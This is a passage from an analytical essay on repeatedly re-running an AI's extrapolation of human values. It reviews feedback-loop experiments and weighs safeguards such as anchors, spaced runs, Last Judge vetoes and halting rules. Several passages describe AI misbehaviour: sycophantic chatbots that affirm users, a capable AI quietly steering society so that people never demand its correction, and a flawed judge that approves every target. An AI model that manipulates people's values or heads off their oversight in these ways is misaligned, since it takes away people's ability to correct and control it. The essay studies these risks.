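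## What repeated refitting has done in experiments and deployed systems

Nobody has run a value extrapolation on a real population, but some existing systems learn from people they have influenced. Companies retrain chatbots on data from people who used earlier versions, and social media feeds choose posts partly based on how readers responded to earlier ones. These systems mostly copy what people say or do and extrapolate very little, so they provide more evidence about this feedback loop than about extrapolation. Studies of real people rarely cover more than one round of the loop, and the studies with many rounds use simulated people.

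### One pass through the loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment that ran one complete pass of a feedback loop with human participants. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, which then classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

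Another 50 people practised the task until they showed no overall bias. They then did it again, seeing the network's answer each time after giving their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were not simply copying its answers.

In the simple model, people who were 3 points off produced a target that was 15 points off, so the responsiveness, s, was about 5. The new participants moved about three quarters of the way to the target, so m was about 0.75. The loop factor is then 1 − 0.75 × (1 − 5), or 4. If the factor stayed at 4, people would go from 3 points off to 12 and then to almost 50, and at 50 they would call every group sad. This is a rough estimate, because the experiment stopped after one pass and used different people at each stage.

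The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot gave it correct answers but switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they gave it random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it called every group sad. A network that cannot tell the groups apart does best by always giving the more common answer, which matches 53% of the labels. Giving each answer as often as it occurs matches only 50.2%. The language learners who always picked the most probable language magnified a slight initial preference in the same way. An AI that reports its single best guess about people's values may therefore exaggerate small majorities, especially where people's wishes are muddled and the evidence is weakest.

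The bias did not grow when people replaced the network. Participants who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group. The people who then saw their answers did not become more biased. Participants who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person also ended up less biased, at 55% instead of 61%. The influence share therefore depends partly on how much authority people give the AI, and they might give a great deal to a system known for working out what wiser people would want.

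### Counting the same opinions twice

A loop can also make people too confident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who are all estimating the same unknown number. In each round, every person takes a noisy measurement and consults an AI that has pooled everyone's latest estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it.

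Suppose there are 100 people. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. When a piece of evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

100 × λ₁ × λ₂

After 100 round trips, the echo's weight falls to less than a hundredth of a percent of its original value if this product is 0.9, and grows almost 14,000-fold if it is 1.1. In the second case, the echo outweighs new measurements, because each round adds only the same small amount of evidence. The group becomes certain of a value that depends largely on chance errors in its early measurements.

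Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the product is at most 1 and settles on a false value if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights exceed 0.1. A larger population does not necessarily raise the product above 1, because people may give less weight to a summary of millions of opinions than to a talk with a few friends.

The equivalent in re-extrapolation is an AI that treats each population's approval of the last target as new evidence that the target was right. As this loop converges, people become more confident, but their confidence comes from hearing their own earlier opinions repeated.

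Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with a language model playing 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from debates on Reddit. In the run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, their views initially clustered at both ends of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was at about 0.9. On all four topics, the group ended near 0.9 or 0.1. The simulated people received no new facts, one of the main things that might have broken up the consensus.

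To look for the same effect in real people, they analysed a year of chatbot logs from 167,062 users. The feedback loop came from updates to the GPT models, because OpenAI trains new versions on more recent human data. The logs covered three of these updates. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On the main version of this measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates.

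The rest of the evidence is less clear. Over the full year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the findings early-stage evidence. The logs also record what people asked about, not what they valued, so a user who stops discussing religion with a chatbot may still have the same religion.

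### People followed for days or weeks

Longer experiments on real people have mostly studied their opinions or their relationship with the AI. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came close to comparing a single reading of people with repeated readings. For five days, 992 participants talked daily with a chatbot about relationships. One group's chatbot received an updated summary of all earlier conversations each day. Another group's chatbot used the same summary of an initial questionnaire throughout, and the remaining participants' chatbot had no memory.

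Continued use changed people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, more than the chatbot's knowledge of them did. The versions did differ in how much people told the chatbot and how they responded to its advice. If values behaved in the same way, giving up re-runs would stop the target from changing as people change, but an AI that had read people only once could still go on moving them toward that target.

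An AI can also weaken the other influences on people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied chatbots that frequently affirm what users already think in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a chatbot as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. In re-extrapolation, friends and family are part of the outside pull that keeps people from ending up wherever the AI's assumptions lead. In the earlier example, such a pull kept people at 25 although the AI expected 20. Halving the pull would leave them at about 23.3.

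When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between styles of chatbot, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. A scheme that re-ran the extrapolation and asked people whether the new target made them feel understood would favour targets that matched their existing views.

On X, the feed algorithm's influence partly lasts through the accounts people choose to follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues, by about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations according to figures the researchers gave to PsyPost (2026). That is two to four times the effect that Velez, Nikolovski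 and Kalla found after eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot, although the studies asked about different opinions.

Switching the algorithm off did not have a comparable opposite effect. The University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. The algorithm therefore still affected what they saw after it was switched off.

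This asymmetry matters for measuring m, because an experiment that switches an algorithm off can miss influence the algorithm has already had. Experiments that switched off the algorithms on Meta's platforms found no political effects, but the algorithms could have influenced users before the experiments began. Similarly, if a designer withdrew an AI tutor from one region after twenty years and saw no change in people's values, the tutor could still have shaped those values earlier.

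### How rare values disappear

Refitting can reduce diversity even if no one tries to persuade anybody. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", in which generative models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) notes that one effect is the loss of rare cases, the "tails" of the original data.

Suppose people write 100 documents, one of which contains an unusual idea. A model learns that the idea appears in 1% of documents and writes 100 new ones at that rate. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents will contain the idea, in which case a second model trained only on them can't learn it. After ten rounds, the idea will have disappeared in about 84% of cases. In the remaining cases it will have become more common, so its average share across many repetitions is still 1% and doesn't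 reveal the loss.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that models can avoid this collapse if they keep the original human data and add each round's output to it. In the example, the original document stays in the collection, so the idea can never disappear completely. The errors also count for less each time. The first batch of new documents makes up half of the collection, the next makes up a third, and so on. Since the effects of independent errors add up as squares, the total over any number of rounds is at most

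1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 0.645

times the squared error from one round of replacement. Even if the rounds never stopped, the typical error would be smaller than after replacing the data once. Another way to measure diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen documents express different ideas. With replacement, this chance falls by 1% per round and is down to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. If the documents accumulate, it stays above 99%.

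Replacing the data corresponds to reading the values of only the people alive at each run, and accumulating it corresponds to counting every earlier population as well. If a minority dies out between two runs, an AI that reads only the living has no evidence of what the minority valued, while one that keeps the earlier readings can still take those values into account.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, the models are meant to reproduce the original documents, so any loss is an error, whereas it may be progress when a population loses a rare value, for example if the value is contempt for some group of people. Second, the numbers are very different. A value held by 1% of eight billion people has 80 million supporters, and random variation alone would take an enormous number of generations to eliminate it. Chance matters mainly for values with very few supporters, or when an AI compresses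 everyone's views into a short summary before acting.

A slight but consistent push is more dangerous than random drift to a minority of 80 million. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) compares the two. In its simulation, a person chooses 10,000 times between four options with the same average reward, while random events change how much the person values each one. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four at similar rates.

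They then added an AI that recommended whichever option it thought the person valued most. The AI was truthful and had no aims of its own. Each recommendation made the option more attractive, but by only 1/200 as much as the random events did. The person ended up choosing one option almost all the time.

Pushes in one direction add up faster than random changes, as a steady bias in the extrapolation does. Over 10,000 steps, pushes of 0.005 move an option's value half as far as random changes of size 1 typically do. The AI also tended to favour whichever option was already ahead, reinforcing a chance lead. All four options gave the same average reward, so measuring the person's satisfaction would not have shown that three of them had disappeared.

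Mitelut and colleagues also tested an AI that saw only the person's initial values and never updated its estimate of them. This slowed the loss of options but did not prevent it. Keeping the initial estimate therefore protects a minority's values only if the target allows for them. A hard limit on how far the AI could change an option's value preserved more of the person's choices, but Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial.

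The outcome may also depend on whether everyone has to share one target. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* models writers who adapt to a language model that may also adapt to them, and finds conditions under which giving each writer a personal model preserves the differences between them. Qiu and colleagues, however, expect personal models to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, since differences between people might survive while each person becomes more fixed in their own views. Coherent extrapolated volition starts by pooling everyone's wishes, so it is more like a single shared model than a set of personal ones.

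### Little drift in a distorted population

A population can also look stable when its values are already wrong. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had language models play about 1,200 people with profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Each profile had a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. Each simulated person had about six conversations on subjects such as the retirement age, with memory carried over from one to the next.

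Atif and colleagues measured drift by comparing the values each simulated person expressed in the first two conversations with those expressed over the whole series. They also compared the final population with the profiles they had assigned. The table gives the results for the three models.

| | Assigned profiles | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed the assigned values at first | – | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
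| Drifted afterwards (strict measure) | – | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Balanced on both scales | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

Very few of the simulated people drifted, but the share with moderate values fell by a third with GPT-4o and by two thirds with Gemma. Several rare combinations of values became more common, so the population did not simply converge on one outlook. Most of the distortion was there from the start, because more than half of the simulated people never expressed the values they were supposed to have.

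For re-extrapolation, the equivalent is a first run that gets people's values wrong and later runs that produce the same wrong result. Atif and colleagues could find the error because they had the survey answers, which did not come from the models. A real scheme would need similar independent evidence, collected before the first run.

The cause of the distortion is not entirely clear. Simulated people told to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of departing from their assigned values. In a smaller test with 82 profiles, removing details such as age, religion and occupation raised the share who expressed their assigned values from 44% to 71% with GPT-4o. These details seem to have led the model to rely on its own assumptions about what such people think.

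This is also a problem for using simulations to predict how re-runs would behave. A designer would probably want to test hundreds of runs on simulated people before trying one on real people, but the results could be stable only because the simulator keeps making the same mistake. Similarly, some of the movement to the extremes among Qiu and colleagues' 100 simulated people may reflect the language model that played them. Qiu and colleagues found that the tendency to retreat to moderate, hedged opinions varied with the model.

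### Where the comparison with values breaks down

Many of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, so researchers could tell whether the loop amplified errors or reduced them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm whose estimates were 25 points too high raised people's average bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The same kind of influence can therefore make people's judgments better or worse, depending on whether the AI is more accurate than they are.

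An extrapolation that adds missing facts should often resemble the accurate algorithm. But on questions about what to care about for its own sake, there are no known correct answers to show whether an accurate or a biased algorithm has influenced people. Their own impressions would be a poor guide, since Glickman and Sharot's participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one, when both had influenced them equally.

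Opinions also seem to move more easily than values. X's algorithm changed people's views on current issues but not which party they identified with. One explanation is that people's deeper commitments resist this kind of influence, which would make m small for the changes that matter most to an extrapolation. The University of St.Gallen suggests another explanation, that political identities may need much longer to shift than an experiment of a few weeks. Atif and colleagues point out that studies of real people over time have generally found stable values, but those people did not live with an AI that was acting on a target.

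None of the experiments included children who grew up under the system's influence. In the earlier example of a ten-year run, newcomers accounted for most of the population's movement, so an experiment on adults would have measured only the smaller part of that movement.

The number of rounds is also hard to translate. At one run per decade, the 10,000 steps in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues would take 100,000 years, but an AI that updated its picture of people every day would complete them in 27 years. Their result is therefore a more urgent warning about continuous updating than about scheduled re-runs, provided that a daily push could be as strong as the one they assumed.

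The evidence on oscillation is weaker still. A swing cannot appear until people have responded to at least two successive targets. Glickman and Sharot stopped after one pass, and the chatbot logs covered three updates. Old data cause slower swings, which could have looked like steady movement in studies this short.

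## Pacing, anchoring and stopping the runs

Designers would have to choose safeguards before knowing whether people's values will settle, swing or drift. They can space the runs out, tie every run to a fixed reference, limit what the AI does with a result, let someone reject it, or stop re-running the extrapolation.

### Spacing the runs out

Longer intervals between runs mean fewer errors per century, but they also give people more time to move towards each target. Suppose people close half of the remaining gap to the target every ten years, s is 1, and each run makes a random error of 0.1. With a run every ten years, after a thousand years people's values are typically 0.5 units from where they began. With a run every forty years, there are 25 runs instead of 100, but people close about 94% of the gap each time, so the typical distance is still 0.47 units. Longer intervals help more against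 a steady bias. A bias of 0.01 per run would move people 0.5 units in a thousand years with ten-year intervals, and 0.23 units with forty-year intervals.

Forty years may be too long anyway. In the earlier illustration, a forecast of people's values that started with an error of 1% was worthless after 33 years, so the AI would spend the last seven years of each interval acting on a target that no longer matched people's values.

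The AI could also average people's values over time. If each run reads the average of the last five populations, including the present one, people drift about half as fast when m is 0.5. A steady bias then takes twice as long to move them a given distance, and random errors take four times as long. Averaging all the populations since the first, with equal weight, works better because the drift from random errors eventually levels off. A steady bias still moves people, though ever more slowly, and it never quite stops because the first population's share of the average shrinks with every run. With s at 1, a bias of 0.1 per run moves them about 0.45 units in 100 runs instead of 5, and about 0.9 in 10,000 runs.

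Yudkowsky writes that his one piece of advice for humanity after such an AI arrives would be to take it slowly. Slow change gives researchers time to compare regions and gives people time to object. But neither slow change nor partial adoption, which damps swings, stops a loop with s above 1 from running away or limits how far a biased loop can go.

### Giving the first population a permanent share

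To limit the distance, something has to pull people back harder the further they go. An anchor does this by giving the first population's values, x₀, a fixed weight λ in every run:

v = (1 − λ)·(result of the extrapolation) + λ·x₀

Take s = 1, m = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and random errors of 0.1. The loop factor is now 0.95 instead of 1, so each run brings people 5% of the way back, and each error moves them by 0.045 instead of 0.05. The average squared displacement stops growing when the amount each run adds equals the amount it removes:

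0.045² / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.021

The square root is about 0.14, so with the anchor the typical displacement stays near 0.14 however many runs follow. Without the anchor, it would be 0.5 after 100 runs and 5 after 10,000.

The anchor also holds back changes that people would be right to make. If something pushes the result of every run by b, people's values end up displaced by

(1 − λ)·b / (1 − (1 − λ)·s)

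With b = 0.1 and s = 0.9, people would move by 1.0 without an anchor but only by 0.47 with an anchor weight of 0.1. The calculation is the same whether the push comes from a flaw in the method or a moral discovery. If people would be right to move the whole way, the anchor permanently keeps them more than half the distance short, even if every later run confirms the discovery.

| Weight of the anchor, λ | Typical displacement from random errors, s = 1 | Final displacement from a push of 0.1, s = 0.9 | Final displacement from a push of 0.1, s = 1 |
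|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.0 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

A weight of 0.01 allows most of the learning when s is 0.9 but gives little protection against a bias when s is 1. A designer who doesn't know s can't tell which case applies.

Anchors can also stop a runaway loop, which slower pacing cannot do. An anchor of weight λ multiplies the responsiveness by 1 − λ, so a loop with s = 1.2 settles if λ is more than about 0.17. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, where s was about 5, λ would have to exceed 0.8, which would leave later people very little influence. An anchor also reduces swings, because it moves negative values of s closer to zero. With s = −3.4 and m = 0.5, a weight of 0.1 is slightly too small to stop the swings from growing, but 0.2 is enough.

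The AI could avoid part of this drawback by keeping detailed records of the first population and extrapolating those people again at every run, using everything learned since. If scientists discover that some animal suffers, the first population's informed wishes change along with everyone else's. The anchor then resists only changes that depend on people having become different. This requires records good enough to extrapolate people long after their deaths, and any mistake in those records becomes permanent.

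A real anchor also needs a way to measure how far apart two moral outlooks are, such as the share of a long list of moral questions on which they disagree, weighted by importance. Nobody has a good way to choose λ either. Testing different values of λ would mean simulating whole civilisations over centuries, and those simulations could contain the same errors as the extrapolation.

### Whose values to use as the anchor

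The people alive just before advanced AI are the obvious choice for an anchor, because they left the best records and the AI had not yet influenced them. But they had prejudices that many of them suspected their descendants would be ashamed of. Most had not received the best education available, and many took their values from religions founded long before modern science. They had barely considered some of the questions that would come up in later runs.

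Anchoring to everyone who has ever lived would give no special status to the generation that happened to build the AI. But about 93% of those people are dead, and they would hold the same share of the weight. The AI would have to work out what people valued in Ice Age America, and views from before the abolition of slavery would count for much more than they do now.

Arbital's reason for leaving the dead out of the first run is that they take no part in current politics. The same reason weakens any anchor over time, including one based on the people of the first run. Ten runs at ten-year intervals take a century, and by then nearly all of those people would be dead.

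A third possibility is to use people who never existed. The AI would start from the world just before its arrival, make many small random changes, and simulate how each version might develop. It would discard histories that end in extinction or loss of human control and have the populations of the remaining ones judge one another's values. Each population would probably prefer its own, but those votes would cancel out, and the real population would aim to stay among the outcomes that the others rate highly.

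This gives no generation a privileged position, but it is unclear whether the imagined societies should follow the same rule. If they do, they will converge, and soon there will be no independent opinions left to consult. Otherwise, they may drift so far apart that their judgements are useless. They would need an anchor of their own to hold them loosely together.

Evolved human nature is the remaining candidate. Human instincts about food, children, fairness and beauty have probably changed little over the last few hundred thousand years, and people in very different cultures share them. Under evolved-values learning, the AI would serve whatever values people have at the time and use these instincts to choose among the actions those values leave open. Genetic changes to people's values would count only if the changed people could survive with Stone Age technology at least as well as unchanged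 people, and changes made with implants would never count.

Suppose psychopathy is mostly genetic, 2–4% of people have it, and society edits the responsible genes out of its children. A few psychopaths could do well by exploiting such a trusting population, so the edited population would not be able to compete in the wild. The change would therefore not count, and the AI would have to keep allowing for the wishes of psychopaths who no longer existed. Now suppose people edit their tendency to dehumanize enemies so that it appears only against groups that have already dehumanized others. Tribes with this change could probably compete with unedited ones, so the change would count. Many people would welcome both edits, but the rule separates them by competitive strength, which has little to do with whether a change is good.

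*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that evolutionary theory defines human values more firmly than coherent extrapolated volition does. The theory can explain why people value things and predict when their instincts will mislead them, as a taste for sugar does when sugar is plentiful. The essay concedes that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. They clearly count against an AI killing everyone, but give little or no guidance on subjects such as the geography of Jupiter's moons. This anchor would not constrain values on questions far from anything our ancestors faced, where an advanced society has the most room to drift.

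A more basic objection is that natural selection may be a poor source of values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce it with an imaginary pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learned you had taken the pill, you should stop relying on the belief, although it could still be true by coincidence. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we similarly have no good reason to trust our values, because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth.

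Some versions target only particular values, such as selfishness, desire for retribution or preference for our own species. If these versions are right, an anchor to evolved instincts would permanently protect some of the values we have least reason to keep. The broadest version undermines all our values, so it would count against every anchor equally, but Dale and Saad consider such arguments the least plausible.

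They favour a parliamentary approach to aligning AI, and a designer could similarly divide the anchor's weight between several candidates. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of a moral parliament, each view has limited influence and can spend more of it on the decisions it cares about most. The rule for deadlock then matters a great deal. Suppose that 1% of the members want everyone else to suffer, that this would be 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good, and that a randomly chosen member decides if talks fail. The expected result of failure for the others is

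0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with this observation and considers it reason enough to reject a random dictator as the fallback.

### A veto that outlives its holders

Whoever the anchor represents, it works in the long run only if later generations cannot remove it. Suppose that by the eighth run nearly everyone wants its weight reduced to zero. If the AI agrees, the anchor fails in the situation it was designed for. If the AI refuses, it enforces a veto that the designers gave the first generation, now dead, over the living. A capable AI would probably avoid refusing openly by noticing the trend decades earlier and steering society so that the demand never arose.

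A temporary anchor avoids this but gives little protection. If the weight starts at 0.1 and halves at every run, all later runs together pull people back only about a tenth of the way. A large majority over several successive runs could be allowed to change the weight, but drift over generations can produce large majorities too. An AI that accepted correction without trying to influence it would let people postpone the choice, but the people who eventually made it might have changed a great deal by then.

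The choice between an anchor and open-ended change may partly reflect temperament. People who like novelty will tend to trust their strange descendants, while people who distrust it will tend to want a limit. Measuring k wouldn't settle their disagreement, but it can show how strong an anchor would need to be. An anchor weight of 0.1 would constrain later people much less than a weight of 0.8.

### Brakes from the 2004 proposal

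Yudkowsky's original text contains several restraints on what the AI does with a result. He designed them mainly for an initial run, and they work differently when the AI applies them to people it has already influenced.

**Warnings count more than instructions.** This rule, which is behind the cheesecake example, restrains change less as people's values move. Suppose instructions lose half their force with each unit of distance and warnings lose a tenth. At a distance of five units, an instruction keeps 3% of its force and a warning keeps 59%. If people have moved three units closer by the second run, the same instruction keeps 25% of its force without any new evidence in its favour, and by the tenth run it may count as common sense. The AI can prevent this by continuing to measure distance from the first population.

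Warnings pose a different problem because they can pile up. If every run adds five prohibitions and none expire, the tenth run inherits 45. Later people may also issue warnings that protect the AI's influence, such as one against letting anyone live without its advice.

**The AI keeps options open where it cannot predict what people will come to want.** This can work as intended on the second run. If the first run could not predict whether people would want to live much longer, the AI could make long lives possible without pressing anyone to choose them, and later see what people decided. By the tenth run, the way the AI presents an option may have determined whether people choose it. People's choices can also become more predictable either because they tried the alternatives and chose one, or because the last community practising an alternative disappeared. The AI should therefore record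 which options people could still take up as well as which ones they chose.

**The AI gives emergency help and leaves the rest to people.** Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would want an AI that removes only the worst dangers and then lets people decide their own future. He also thinks it should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might someday have no way to work out what they want except by asking the AI.

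This advice suits repeated runs because an AI that doesn't argue puts fewer of its own opinions into the next run's input. But its silence also hides reasoning that an outside reviewer would want to inspect. The definition of an emergency may also expand between runs. In the first run, emergencies might mean famine and plague, but by a tenth run, on people who have never been ill, they might include boredom. Designers could define emergencies by fixed measures, such as deaths and hunger, so that the threshold doesn't drop as people become more comfortable.

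### Letting someone refuse the result

Yudkowsky's Last Judge gives only a single yes or no. This follows from a wider rule that the AI's builders may stop it but not direct it. They can always decline to launch an AI whose plans horrify them, but correcting its plans in detail would amount to taking over the world. A refusal before the first run leaves humanity no worse off than before.

On later runs that is no longer true. By the second run, the AI may be producing most of the food and medicine, and by the tenth, nobody may know how to manage without it. If refusing a new target meant switching the AI off, a judge would approve almost anything. Refusal therefore needs a tolerable outcome, such as another ten years under the previous target or an AI that maintains only basic services. The designers would have to arrange this before the first run, while switching the AI off was still a real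 possibility.

Arbital describes the conflict that makes a judge necessary. If its imagined Ancient Greeks had looked at their AI's result, they might have overridden it because it contained too few glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused on principle to look, a programming mistake might have turned their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to let a single volunteer look and answer only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that nobody else learns what the volunteer saw. Even looking is risky, because the simulated future could contain material that manipulates whoever examines it.

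A more elaborate check addresses the fear that most people, however well informed, would happily own artificial people as slaves. The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the project's contributors and checks whether they would accept the first result. If they would not, it extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of them that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely.

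When the process is run repeatedly, someone must decide who counts as a contributor. If the contributors are always the people who built the AI, then by the tenth run this check gives another veto to people who have died. If they are whoever maintains the AI at the time, the AI has probably shaped them more than it has shaped almost anyone else.

Judges also make mistakes, and the more bad targets they see, the more likely they are to approve one. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad targets. If the designers present three bad ones in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 49%, and with twelve it is 93%. Arbital objects to taking a dozen tries at defining the extrapolation because the one that finally passes is likely to be the one whose flaws are all hidden. If ten runs each produce one bad target, the same judge has an 89% chance of approving at least one.

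*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* examines what can go wrong if the judge is an extrapolated person with an off switch. The switch might fail, or reckless people might remove it because they are sure their target is right. Sensible people might disable it after repeated refusals if they decide the judge is probably malfunctioning and fear that a rival is about to launch something worse. Repeated runs make this last outcome more likely, because people who have seen several false alarms have a reason to ignore the next alarm.

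The judge may also have the fault it is supposed to catch. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, and their method, applied to someone called Steve, extrapolates something that is not quite Steve. The resulting judge is intelligent enough to know that it did not come from a human, and it approves every target because it feels it has no right to interfere with human projects. Steve doesn't object either, because he doesn't understand the mistake. Requiring the judge to endorse the method that produced it can make this worse, by selecting minds that cannot see what is wrong with the method.

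The essay compares such a judge to a seat belt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes crashes harmless. Repeated runs would be safer with several judges chosen by different methods, including some ordinary people whom nobody has extrapolated. Some of them should come from communities that the AI has influenced as little as possible.

### When to stop

**A cap on the number of runs** would suit designers who expect each run to add more errors than it removes. Suppose s is 1, m is 0.5 and a flaw pushes every target by 0.1. Three runs move people by 0.15, and without a cap they would keep moving indefinitely. But the third target is 0.2, and if the AI continues to serve it, people will keep moving until they reach it. A cap therefore limits the drift but makes the last target permanent, unless the AI also withdraws. A cap also gives people a reason to fight over the final run,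 because they know no later run can correct it.

**Halting the runs when successive results differ too much** would suit those who fear sudden failure. It extends Yudkowsky's rule that an AI faced with too much unpredictability should suspend itself or call a programmer. The threshold has to allow for noise. With s = 1, m = 0.5 and random errors of 0.1, successive targets typically differ by about 0.11. A threshold about three times as large, 0.34, would seldom cause a false alarm, but a bias that moves the target by 0.05 per run could go undetected indefinitely. If the AI also compares each new target with the first one, the accumulated shift exceeds the threshold at the eighth run.

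Such a halt would also have blocked rapid reforms that we now admire. It should prompt an investigation by people who can restart the runs if they find a good explanation for a large change.

Yudkowsky prefers **handing over to direct voting** once people's votes match their extrapolated wishes, because he sees the AI as a way to give humanity time to grow up.

In a loop, however, people can match the target because they have moved to it. In the earlier example, the target moved 2 points while people moved 10, and by the end the two agreed completely. The test for handing over is therefore easiest to pass where the AI has had the most influence. A safer test would also require that people voted well on new questions before hearing the AI's view, and that they could still run their society without it.

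**Locking in values permanently** appeals to people who think further drift is likely to be worse than the mistakes they already have. It protects later generations from a runaway loop, but also prevents them from correcting anything the first generations got wrong. Designers can reduce this problem by locking in only a few things, such as protections against extinction and against permanent loss of people's ability to govern themselves, and leaving everything else open.

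Yudkowsky wants the initial arrangement to avoid irreversible steps, which is a reason to leave this option until last. By the same reasoning, a temporary halt should come before a cap, and permanent rules should come after people have had time to live under temporary ones.

### What to measure before the next run

Designers could refuse to begin another run until they have answers to these questions:

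- How strongly does the target respond to people's present values? If s might be 1 or more, the next run needs an anchor strong enough to bring (1 − λ)·s below 1.
- How much of the change since the last run did the AI cause, judging by regions that received its services later?
- How far are people's values from those of the first population, as well as from those at the last run?
- Did the gap between people and the target close because the AI learned or because people moved?
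- Could people have noticed, questioned and refused the influences that changed them?
- How old are the data, and have the effects of the last target had time to appear?
- Which minority values and ways of life have disappeared since the first run, and did the people who held them give them up willingly?
- Do judges chosen by a different method accept the new target?
- If they refuse it, can people live with what happens next?
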